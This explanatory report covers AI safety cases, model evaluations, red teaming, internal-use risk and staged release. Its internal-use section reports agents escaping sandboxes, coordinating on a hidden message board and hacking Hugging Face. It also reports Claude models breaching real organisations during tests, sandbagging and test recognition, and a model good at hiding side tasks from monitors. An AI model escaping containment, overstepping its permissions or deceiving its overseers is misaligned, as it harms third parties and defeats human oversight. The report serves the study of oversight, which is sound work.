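A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a particular system in a particular use is acceptable. It starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not significantly increase successful attacks on hospitals". The developer supports this with smaller claims, each with its own evidence. These might be that the model's filter stops nearly all unskilled attackers, that the model gives skilled attackers little help they do not already have, and that nobody is likely to steal the weights. A reader can then see which claim is weakest and what happens to the conclusion if it is false.

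A safety case differs from a threshold mainly in the burden of proof. A threshold requires extra safeguards once there is enough evidence that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety case requires the developer to show that the model is safe enough, so missing evidence counts against release.

Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" at each threshold that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely, or that AI systems will not carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. When sabotage is barely plausible, the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the models can't do. As models improve, developers will probably also need to restrict and monitor them, and to show that the models do not tend to deceive people. If AI systems do much of the research behind the argument, developers must also consider whether those systems have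 manipulated the evidence. Google DeepMind announced in September 2025 that it reviews safety cases before releasing models that reach its relevant capability levels.

People who already believe a system is safe may write a safety case that simply confirms their belief. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. AI companies have even stronger reasons to reach a convenient conclusion because they have a conflict of interest over releases. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument, and says the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

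### How much risk is acceptable?

A safety case also needs a definition of acceptable risk, and other industries have set numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. None of the three frameworks in the table sets a comparable limit.

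Ziosi and colleagues leave open how to tie acceptance criteria for frontier AI to actual harm. The aviation and nuclear figures apply to machines with a specific purpose and setting. A billion hours of safe operation is much harder to define for a model that writes poems for one user and probes networks for another.

Developers often assess only how much risk a model adds compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baselines vary from human performance to a company's previous model or its competitors' models. When the baseline is the previous model, small increases can accumulate unnoticed. If each new model adds 5% to the risk of the one before, the total risk more than doubles after fifteen releases. European transport regulators also compare new systems with existing ones, but they prevent this increase by requiring each new system to be at least as safe as the best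 existing one.

Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other developers create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its board. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

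It is also unclear how a company should weigh risks against benefits. Anthropic says it will explain in its risk reports whether benefits justify the risks, but Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit where uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. A company could instead choose the option that does tolerably well across many possible futures, as planners do for climate and disaster risks. In the hospital example, that would favour the tighter safeguards, which keep the harm under the limit whether criminals make 500 attempts or 10,000. But this approach is largely untested for frontier AI, and someone still has to choose the limit. Tern's developer would earn money from the release while hospitals and their patients bore the added harm, which is a strong reason not to leave that choice to the developer alone.

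## Model evaluations and red teaming

A company that judges its model too weak to be dangerous is usually relying on model evaluations. The main kinds of test answer different questions:

| Test | Question | Example for Tern |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability evaluation** | What can the model do at its best? | Can Tern break into a copy of a hospital network? |
| **Propensity evaluation** | What does the model tend to do when it could do otherwise? | When an engineer asks Tern to repair one server, does it change others without permission? |
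| **Safeguard testing** | Do the protections hold? | Does the filter stop a criminal who claims to be a security tester? |
| **Red teaming** | How could somebody make the model or its safeguards fail? | What can a team of hackers get Tern to do in a week? |

Red teaming is a search for failures, done by people or other AI models, so it can serve any of the other three purposes.

If a model refuses to attack a mock hospital network, that is a success in safeguard testing. In a capability evaluation, the same refusal does not show whether the model could have broken in, and testers who record it as a failed attack will underestimate the model. Capability tests can also miss unwanted behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than its predecessor to take actions users had not asked for, though it seldom did so. A test of coding skill would not have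 shown this tendency.

Human red teaming is slow. The UK's AI Security Institute describes two versions in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In one, experts check whether a model can help with each step of a particular crime. In the other, they start from a broad goal, such as "make a lot of money", and see how far the model gets them. Either way, they usually try each scenario only once.

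Automated searches can look for weaknesses for longer than human testers can. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of one A100 chip running for about 80 years to search for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards on many different harmful requests. It also tested the model against attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads. GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks through connected apps but 0.910 against a stronger set aimed at search and other tools, so a perfect score against known attacks is weak evidence about new ones.

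Developers publish many of their evaluation results in system cards, documents released with a model that describe its tests and safeguards. These cards are the best public source on how companies test their models, but the companies write them. Anthropic's September card is more than 200 pages long, and the company ran most of the evaluations in it.

### A biology evaluation, step by step

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, which share the same weights. Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted users. One of the card's evaluations tests whether the model could help someone make a known biological weapon.

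Testers first write a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. Anthropic took both parts from its weapons threshold. The company gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of basic technical training.

Directly testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon would mean helping someone make one, so testers use proxy tasks. Anthropic used two long tasks on planning how to acquire a virus, a set of virology questions with images, and a task on designing DNA fragments that get past screening at companies that make DNA to order.

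**Elicitation** means getting the model's best performance. The finished model tended to refuse the test tasks, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the safeguards behind these refusals. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

**Baseline.** A score needs something to compare it with. On the virology questions, human experts averaged 0.221 out of 1.

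**Threshold.** Anthropic specified which scores it would consider notable. For the virology questions, the model only had to match the experts.

| Proxy task | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA that evades screening | Success with all 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |

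Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the company's capability threshold for known weapons. It treated the model as if it had, and applied filters, access controls and protections against theft of the model's weights.

Anthropic plans to drop the DNA task. It doubts that the task is meaningful, because the automatic grading could pass a design that would not produce a working virus and fail one that would. Anthropic had also updated the software for the virology questions. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 on the old version (0.59 to 0.56) but lower on the new one (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. But such differences are far too small to explain the gap between 0.58 and the experts' 0.221.

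Anthropic's assessment of new kinds of weapon relied much more on judgement. It asked experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of this higher threshold, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

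This leaves it unclear what result would have changed the company's mind. Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November system card for the next model, but agrees that the model had not crossed the threshold. One warning sign is that 13 of 16 participants in one exercise and 14 of 16 in another thought that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours available. It is reassuring, though, that no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

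### How much did models help novices in a laboratory?

An uplift study measures how much access to a model improves people's performance on a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not show.

The largest public trial of laboratory biology illustrates why that caution is sensible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

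The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus, which are core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the list of available materials included some they did not need.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

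Too few people finished for this result to show that the models were useless. The main comparison is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold improvement from mid-2025 models used by novices in this way, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from none. The newest models are also more than a year ahead of the ones it tested.

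### What 50 failures can rule out

Even a test with no successes leaves room for a surprisingly high success rate. Suppose Tern fails to break into a network in 50 independent trials. If its true chance of success on each trial is p, the chance that all 50 fail is (1 − p)^50. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%

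A quick approximation is to divide three by the number of trials. The consequences depend on how often people try the same thing after release:

| Trials without a success | Upper limit on success rate | Successes in a million attempts, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. Most uses of a model are also not attempts to break into hospitals. If one use in 10,000 were, a million uses would include 100 attempts, and the limit from 50 clean trials would allow about six successes. But to rule out a failure rate of even one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 clean trials, which is feasible for automated questions but impossible for eight-week laboratory trials.

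The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble what happens after release. If the 50 trials are ten attempts at each of five networks, and Tern either can or cannot break into a given network, the testers have only five independent results, and the upper limit is 45%. Criminals can also look for the kinds of network Tern is best at breaking into, so the average over a test set may understate their chances.

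OpenAI has partly addressed the problem of rare failures. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past GPT-5.5 conversations from users who allowed this and had the new model write the final reply in each. It then used automated labels to count the replies that broke its rules. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 per 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. A test with 50 trials would miss a failure that rare more than 99% of the time.

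OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 itself and found that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.2, with larger errors for rarer violations. The method works well for things many people already do. It is less informative about determined attackers, who are rare in ordinary conversations, or about requests people will make only once they have a more capable model.

Small human trials are easy to over-interpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how well novices could plan the reconstruction of a virus with help from the Beam model and from Kimi K3. It acknowledges that the sample was small and included a significant outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant. It nevertheless concludes that neither model offers "material bio uplift" to novices. That conclusion is too strong, because a trial too small to distinguish the two models may also be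 too small to detect that either one helps some novices a great deal. The report does treat the trial as only one piece of evidence.

### From "it did not" to "it cannot"

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself in testing. To get from a result like this to the claim that a model cannot do something, a developer needs several further premises:

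1. Testers brought out the model's best performance.
2. The test was close enough to the real task, and no harder.
3. The model did not perform differently because it recognised the test.
4. Nobody will make the model more capable later with new tools or further training.
5. Testers had enough time to make enough attempts.

Showing that a model has a capability takes much less evidence than showing that it lacks one, because a few successes on realistic tasks are enough. A model meets OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, Critical, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of September 3, 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach that level.

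Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

**Weak elicitation.** The AI Security Institute tries different prompts, trains models further on the task, breaks safeguards and builds software that lets a model use tools or try repeatedly, but admits it has a long way to go before it can claim to match a motivated attacker. Ordinary users get even less out of models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. One organiser of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), reported that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, even though images might have helped the models find mistakes in the participants' experiments.

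To avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, developers test versions without refusal training and give them tools. OpenAI also shows how GPT-5.6's scores change as reasoning effort increases, which is more informative than a single score. If scores are still rising at the highest setting, the testers have probably not found the model's limit. Scores will be too high, however, if testers refine their prompts on the same questions they use for the final test.

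How well people answer questions about experiments is evidently a poor proxy for how well they carry them out. Zhang and colleagues asked novices to do biology tasks on computers, such as answering questions about virology experiments. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. But the laboratory trial, which used models of the same generation, found no significant benefit.

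In that case, the models looked more dangerous in the computer tests than in the laboratory trial. If a developer claims that a model cannot do something, the greater worry is that the test was harder or narrower than the real task. The laboratory trial banned participants from asking anyone for help, but a real attacker might have a trained accomplice. The AI Security Institute also found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of low ability in the others.

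Companies try to reduce this problem by using more realistic tests as models improve. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the Forum's member companies do this. They may first show that a new model is weaker than one they already consider safe. If it is not, they can test whether it removes a specific bottleneck, such as novices' lack of laboratory skills. The most demanding option is to simulate a large part of an attack and compare how people perform with and without the model.

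Even a good simulation leaves out part of the risk, because an attacker needs more than laboratory skills. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold improvement, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high.

A model that recognises it is being tested might deliberately do badly on a capability test (sandbagging) or behave better in a propensity test than it would in normal use. Either would make it look safer than it is, and repeating the test would not help if the model recognised it every time.

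Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1. But the company also found the model unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

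Developers look for signs that a model recognises a test in its written reasoning, such as remarks about how a grader will score the answer. Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. These methods can reveal a problem, but finding nothing is weaker evidence that there is none, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use is probably more reliable. OpenAI's practice of testing new models on past conversations helps because the prompts come from real users, although the new model's replies do not reach anyone.

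A model can become more useful to an attacker after testing, even if its weights stay the same. A developer may connect it to the web or let it handle longer documents, and outsiders may find better prompts or build better software around it. According to METR, outsiders could take months to develop such tools, and the test results may be out of date by then.

The AI Security Institute suggests testing models again after updates and when outsiders make significant advances. OpenAI said it would keep searching for jailbreaks after releasing GPT-5.6 and would fix and retest any that people reported. This approach works while the developer controls access to the model. If anyone can download the weights, the developer has to consider before release what others might later add to the model.

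The time between finishing a model and releasing it is often too short for thorough testing. Companies typically have days or a few weeks, according to a METR publication. The AI Security Institute estimates that its quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Full expert red teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks. New models can also appear before a study ends, and four frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was under way.

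The results of a long trial may be outdated by the time it ends. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI tools such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The study reported limited evidence of uplift. Eight months later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold.

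METR's author proposes testing several models together in thorough trials about twice a year, and using the results to check the faster tests that companies run on each model in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology question sets, but it took four people more than a year. He considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than the cost. The proposal covers only releases that a company can at least partly reverse, such as by tightening safeguards, and only when a few months of higher risk would be tolerable.

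Larger trials before release are possible. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial on an unreleased frontier model. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks.

Developers can also stop relying on the claim that a model cannot do something. OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the model needed them, and Anthropic took a similar approach with Mythos 5.1. This is a sensible response to inconclusive tests, but it inconveniences legitimate users. For example, Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters to keep blocking some harmless requests.

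It also means that safety depends more on the safeguards, and part of the evidence for them is again a test that found no problem. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but its testers had limited time to look for one, while attackers can keep looking for as long as the model is available.

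## Use of a model inside the company before release

A company's staff have often used a frontier model for weeks or months before its release. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced the model on April 7. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) says that recent models have probably had shorter periods of internal use, though outsiders often do not know the dates.

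For Mythos Preview, "before deployment" could therefore mean before internal use began on February 24 or before customers got access on April 7. An assessment that finished on April 6 would have met the second deadline but missed the first by about six weeks. Some models never leave the company, so an assessment tied to release may never happen. Most experts in the 2023 survey agreed that labs should treat internal use like external release.

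### Internal use and testing

Internal use means that a company uses its own model for real work, such as writing code or running experiments. Testing means running a model to learn about it. The distinction depends on the company's purpose, which is a poor guide to the danger:

| Case | Testing or internal use? | Can Tern affect real systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Tern attacks a mock hospital network on a machine with no outside connections | Testing | No |
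| Tern writes code that engineers add to the company's products | Internal use | Yes |
| Tern runs evaluations of its successor on the company's live servers | Internal use of Tern, testing of the successor | Yes |
| Tern attacks a mock network from a machine that shares services with other teams | Testing | Yes, if it finds a way out |

When a company chooses safeguards, what the model can reach matters more than why the company is running it. An agent that tests another model on live infrastructure is doing real work. It needs permission to start programs and record results, and if it is faulty or deceptive, it could make a dangerous successor look safe. The mock attack from a shared machine is easier to overlook because everyone involved would call it a test, but Tern could do as much damage there as in ordinary use.

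Delaney and colleagues also count a model that is already public if the staff version has extra abilities, wider access or weaker filters. This makes sense because an assessment of the public version may not hold for the staff version.

### Why the risks differ inside a company

When the company's engineers use Tern, it may be able to reach the company's code, its security controls, the systems that train new models and the model weights, whereas a customer's Tern can normally reach only what the customer connects to it. Some staff also use "helpful-only" versions, so an employee who wanted help with a cyberattack would face fewer refusals than a member of the public.

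A model that helps build its successors can cause harm that outlasts it. If it writes training code or grades the next model's answers, it could pass on a flaw, by accident or through deliberate sabotage, and later models could pass that flaw on again. Companies may also become reluctant to release models that greatly speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors too. The most capable models would then stay internal for longer.

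Few outsiders can notice when something goes wrong with an internal model, because the customers and independent researchers who find faults in released models don't have access to it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that even outside evaluators have mostly tested models through an external interface, which reveals little about how a model interacts with the company's own systems.

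### What an internal-use risk report should contain

Delaney and colleagues published their guide to internal-use risk reports in April 2026, partly because the rules in California, New York and the EU let companies decide most of what the reports contain. The guide covers two sources of danger, a model that misbehaves without being told to and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. Either could sabotage AI research, cause a catastrophe such as a large-scale cyberattack, or copy the model's weights out of the company.

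For each source, the guide covers means, motive and opportunity. The table gives some of the evidence that a company should report:

| | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The model acts on its own** | How much of the company's engineering work it can do, and whether it can hide its reasoning | What it does when it appears to be unwatched, and how often it cheats on tasks | What it can access, how much of its code goes live without human review, and what share of known bad behaviour the monitors catch |
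| **An insider misuses the model** | How much more it helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do | Background checks and past breaches of security rules | How many people can use versions with weaker filters, and who has access to the weights |

These kinds of evidence will not stay equally useful. The argument that a model is too weak to cause harm will fail as models improve. Limits on access work only as long as the model can't get around them, so companies need to keep trying to break their own controls. Delaney and colleagues expect that safety will eventually depend mostly on whether models are inclined to do harm, which is also hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

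A company would write a new safety case for any internal system riskier than everything it has released, perhaps because it is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If a change or an incident undermined an existing case, the company would have 14 days to update it. The company would also report every three months regardless. Reports should include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. Details about insiders should go to regulators confidentially, since those details could help a malicious employee.

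The guide requires a company to show only that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI. This standard lets risk build up from one release to the next, as does a comparison with the company's previous model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. It ran them as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and in many cases did not allow them to use the internet or communicate with each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents got around both restrictions. On May 12, an agent left a note for other agents in a software-download service that the sandboxes shared. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet through the same service.

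One OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May. On July 4, the agents overloaded the service and it stopped working. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board or what the agents had been using it for. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests, and by July 8 the agents had internet access and a message board again.

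The test behind the incident required agents to attack software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems. On July 11 they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of servers there and obtained a limited amount of private data, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

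An investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack (described in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). Some agents refused to join in. Another hesitated because it had no authorisation, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most already had the right answer, but wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it.

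Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*), and announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in, and the company connected the two events the next day.

OpenAI already had monitors that might have prevented this, but it was not using them on the evaluations involved in the incident. The monitors search a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and they covered many of OpenAI's main training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI believes its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight to catch this kind of behaviour.

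The agents also ran without the instructions and controls that OpenAI's models normally have when in public use. In a test after the incident, running a model with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure.

Months earlier, at least two employees had emailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report republished by The Straits Times. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and the employees told the New York Times that OpenAI added no security measures in response. A company spokesperson told the newspaper that OpenAI takes every security report and concern seriously. But the employees'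 complaint closely matches the gap in monitoring that OpenAI later acknowledged, so the company can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

OpenAI locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training. It built stricter sandboxes, limited internet access further and began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. It also made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good results. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. By November 18, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

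### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search records of more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The incidents went back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model (Moyo, *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests*, 2026).

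Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model got into a live database and another scanned about 9,000 targets. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 real computers. In September, Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth case in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.

In the first three cases, the models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environments, because Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, had left access on by mistake. The models' instructions had described the environments as sealed. The same error affected Meta, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta had told a model to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name.

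Anthropic distinguished its cases, which it called a containment failure, from OpenAI's. The distinction is fair, since a model that attacks what it takes for a mock target is less worrying than one that knowingly leaves its sandbox, but it made little difference to the organisations that the models hacked. Anthropic's cases also show a gap in the guide's taxonomy, which covers rogue models and malicious insiders but not honest mistakes like Irregular's. Some of the evidence the guide describes, such as tests of network controls, might still have revealed the open connection.

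The low rate of incidents, three in 141,000 runs, does not measure how often Claude would attack a real system if it could, because most of the environments may have been properly sealed. No one at Anthropic had noticed the incidents before the review, although the earliest was about three months old.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations while it investigated with Irregular and METR. According to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*, the company planned stronger containment, closer monitoring of test records and more oversight of environments that contractors run.

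### Should the main assessment come before internal use?

Whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, Delaney and colleagues want the developer to make the case that the model is safe. Much of the possible harm can happen before release. If someone copies the weights, a later assessment cannot undo that. A model that has spent weeks working on safety research could also have tampered with the evidence that a later assessment relies on.

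The Hugging Face incident strengthens this argument. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage, so an assessment tied to release would not have covered it. Testing a finished product with all its safeguards could also have understated the danger of the version running inside OpenAI by a factor of about a hundred.

The main objection to an early assessment is that it would slow safety research. Researchers have to work with a strong model to learn how it fails, and they can't assess it thoroughly without running it. They sometimes also need weaker safeguards to see what it can do. If nobody could use the model during the weeks that full red teaming can take, the people designing monitors for it would have to use an older one. OpenAI says its new controls have already caused significant delays to frontier research.

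This is a good reason not to require a full assessment before anyone uses the model, but a much weaker reason to go without containment and monitoring, because a monitor can read a model's reasoning without blocking the behaviour that researchers want to study. Going without them did not save OpenAI time. The company paused training of its Astra model for two weeks, according to an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. The executives in the New York Times report also wanted to release models quickly, which is a different goal from making them safe.

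A company could instead run a short check before the first internal use, keep the model's permissions narrow, and complete the full assessment before widening them. Anthropic took a similar first step before using Mythos Preview internally, with a 24-hour review that included checks for sandbagging. One day is a short delay for a model that is then used internally for six weeks. But the AI Security Institute's quickest automated tests take a few days, so a 24-hour review can catch only the more obvious problems.

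Even a check before internal use can come too late. OpenAI's agents left their first messages and reached the internet during training, before there was a finished model to assess. A company therefore needs to do some assessment before it gives a model in training any tools or a network connection, and to monitor the model from then on.

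## Staged release and structured access

Once a company is ready to let outsiders use a model, it has to decide who gets it first and what they can do with it. Staged release concerns when people get access and how many of them do, with the developer learning from each step before taking the next. Structured access concerns what people can do with the model, which they use through a channel the developer controls. A company can do either without the other, as four ways of releasing the hypothetical model Tern show:

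| | Everyone at once | In steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Through the developer's channel** | Tern opens to the public as an app on Monday | Fifty hospitals use the app in May, and the public gets it in July |
| **As downloadable weights** | Anyone can download Tern on Monday | Anyone can download a small version in May and the full one in July |

A release counts as a stage only if what happens during it could change the plan for later releases. Tern's release in May, for example, is a stage only if something that happens in May could change the plan for July. A rollout can also be slow for practical reasons. In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to subscribers gradually because demand was hard to predict and computing capacity was limited.

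### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, distinguishes six levels of access:

1. **Fully closed:** nobody outside the developer can use the model.
2. **Gradual or staged:** access widens over time.
3. **Hosted:** people use the model on the developer's website or app.
4. **Cloud-based or API:** programmers connect their own software to a model on the developer's servers.
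5. **Downloadable:** anyone can get the weights.
6. **Fully open:** anyone can also get the other components, such as the training data and code.

The second level, staged release, fits awkwardly because it describes how access changes over time, while the other five describe what access outsiders have at a given moment. A staged release could pass through several of them. The levels also don't rank models by danger, since a weak model that anyone can download may do less harm than a strong hosted model with a poor filter. Solaiman mainly argues that each level trades one problem for another. Closed models concentrate power in the companies that own them, and open models make misuse harder to prevent.

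In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) made an early case for options between publishing AI software and keeping it secret. AI software is information, but it is also a tool that people can use without having a copy. A developer can therefore block dangerous uses while allowing safe ones. To do this, it must limit what users can do and stop them from removing the limits by altering or reverse-engineering the system. Both are much easier when the model runs on the developer's servers than on the user's own machine.

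Fable 5 uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry. When they detect one, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted security teams got the same model without the filters on hacking requests, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

These controls have drawbacks. Fable 5 initially passed most biology and chemistry requests, including harmless ones, to a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps records of all traffic for 30 days, partly to spot attacks that spread across many requests, and some business customers may not want their traffic kept. Limiting access also doesn't by itself stop competitors from training their own models on a model's answers (distillation), so Anthropic has classifiers for that too.

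### GPT-2

The first well-known staged release was that of GPT-2, an OpenAI model that wrote coherent paragraphs. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so in February 2019 it published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

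OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages but without structured access, because people could download each version. OpenAI couldn't monitor how people used their copies or take them back. It could only decide whether to publish the next size.

OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), reports minimal evidence that GPT-2 was misused. The company gave this as one reason for publishing the two largest versions, along with what it had learned about beneficial uses and from its research partners. Misuse may have been rare because GPT-2 was too weak to interest criminals or because the delay helped people prepare, or it may have happened where OpenAI wasn't looking. The way people use a small model is also weak evidence of how they will use one 12 times the size.

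The staged release of GPT-2 showed that a lab could hold back its best model for nine months, study it with outsiders in the meantime and still publish it, but not that the delay prevented any harm.

### What a stage can reveal

Suppose Tern gives a user working attack code once in every 100,000 conversations. If these failures are independent, the chance of at least one in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

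| Conversations | Chance of at least one failure | Average number of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

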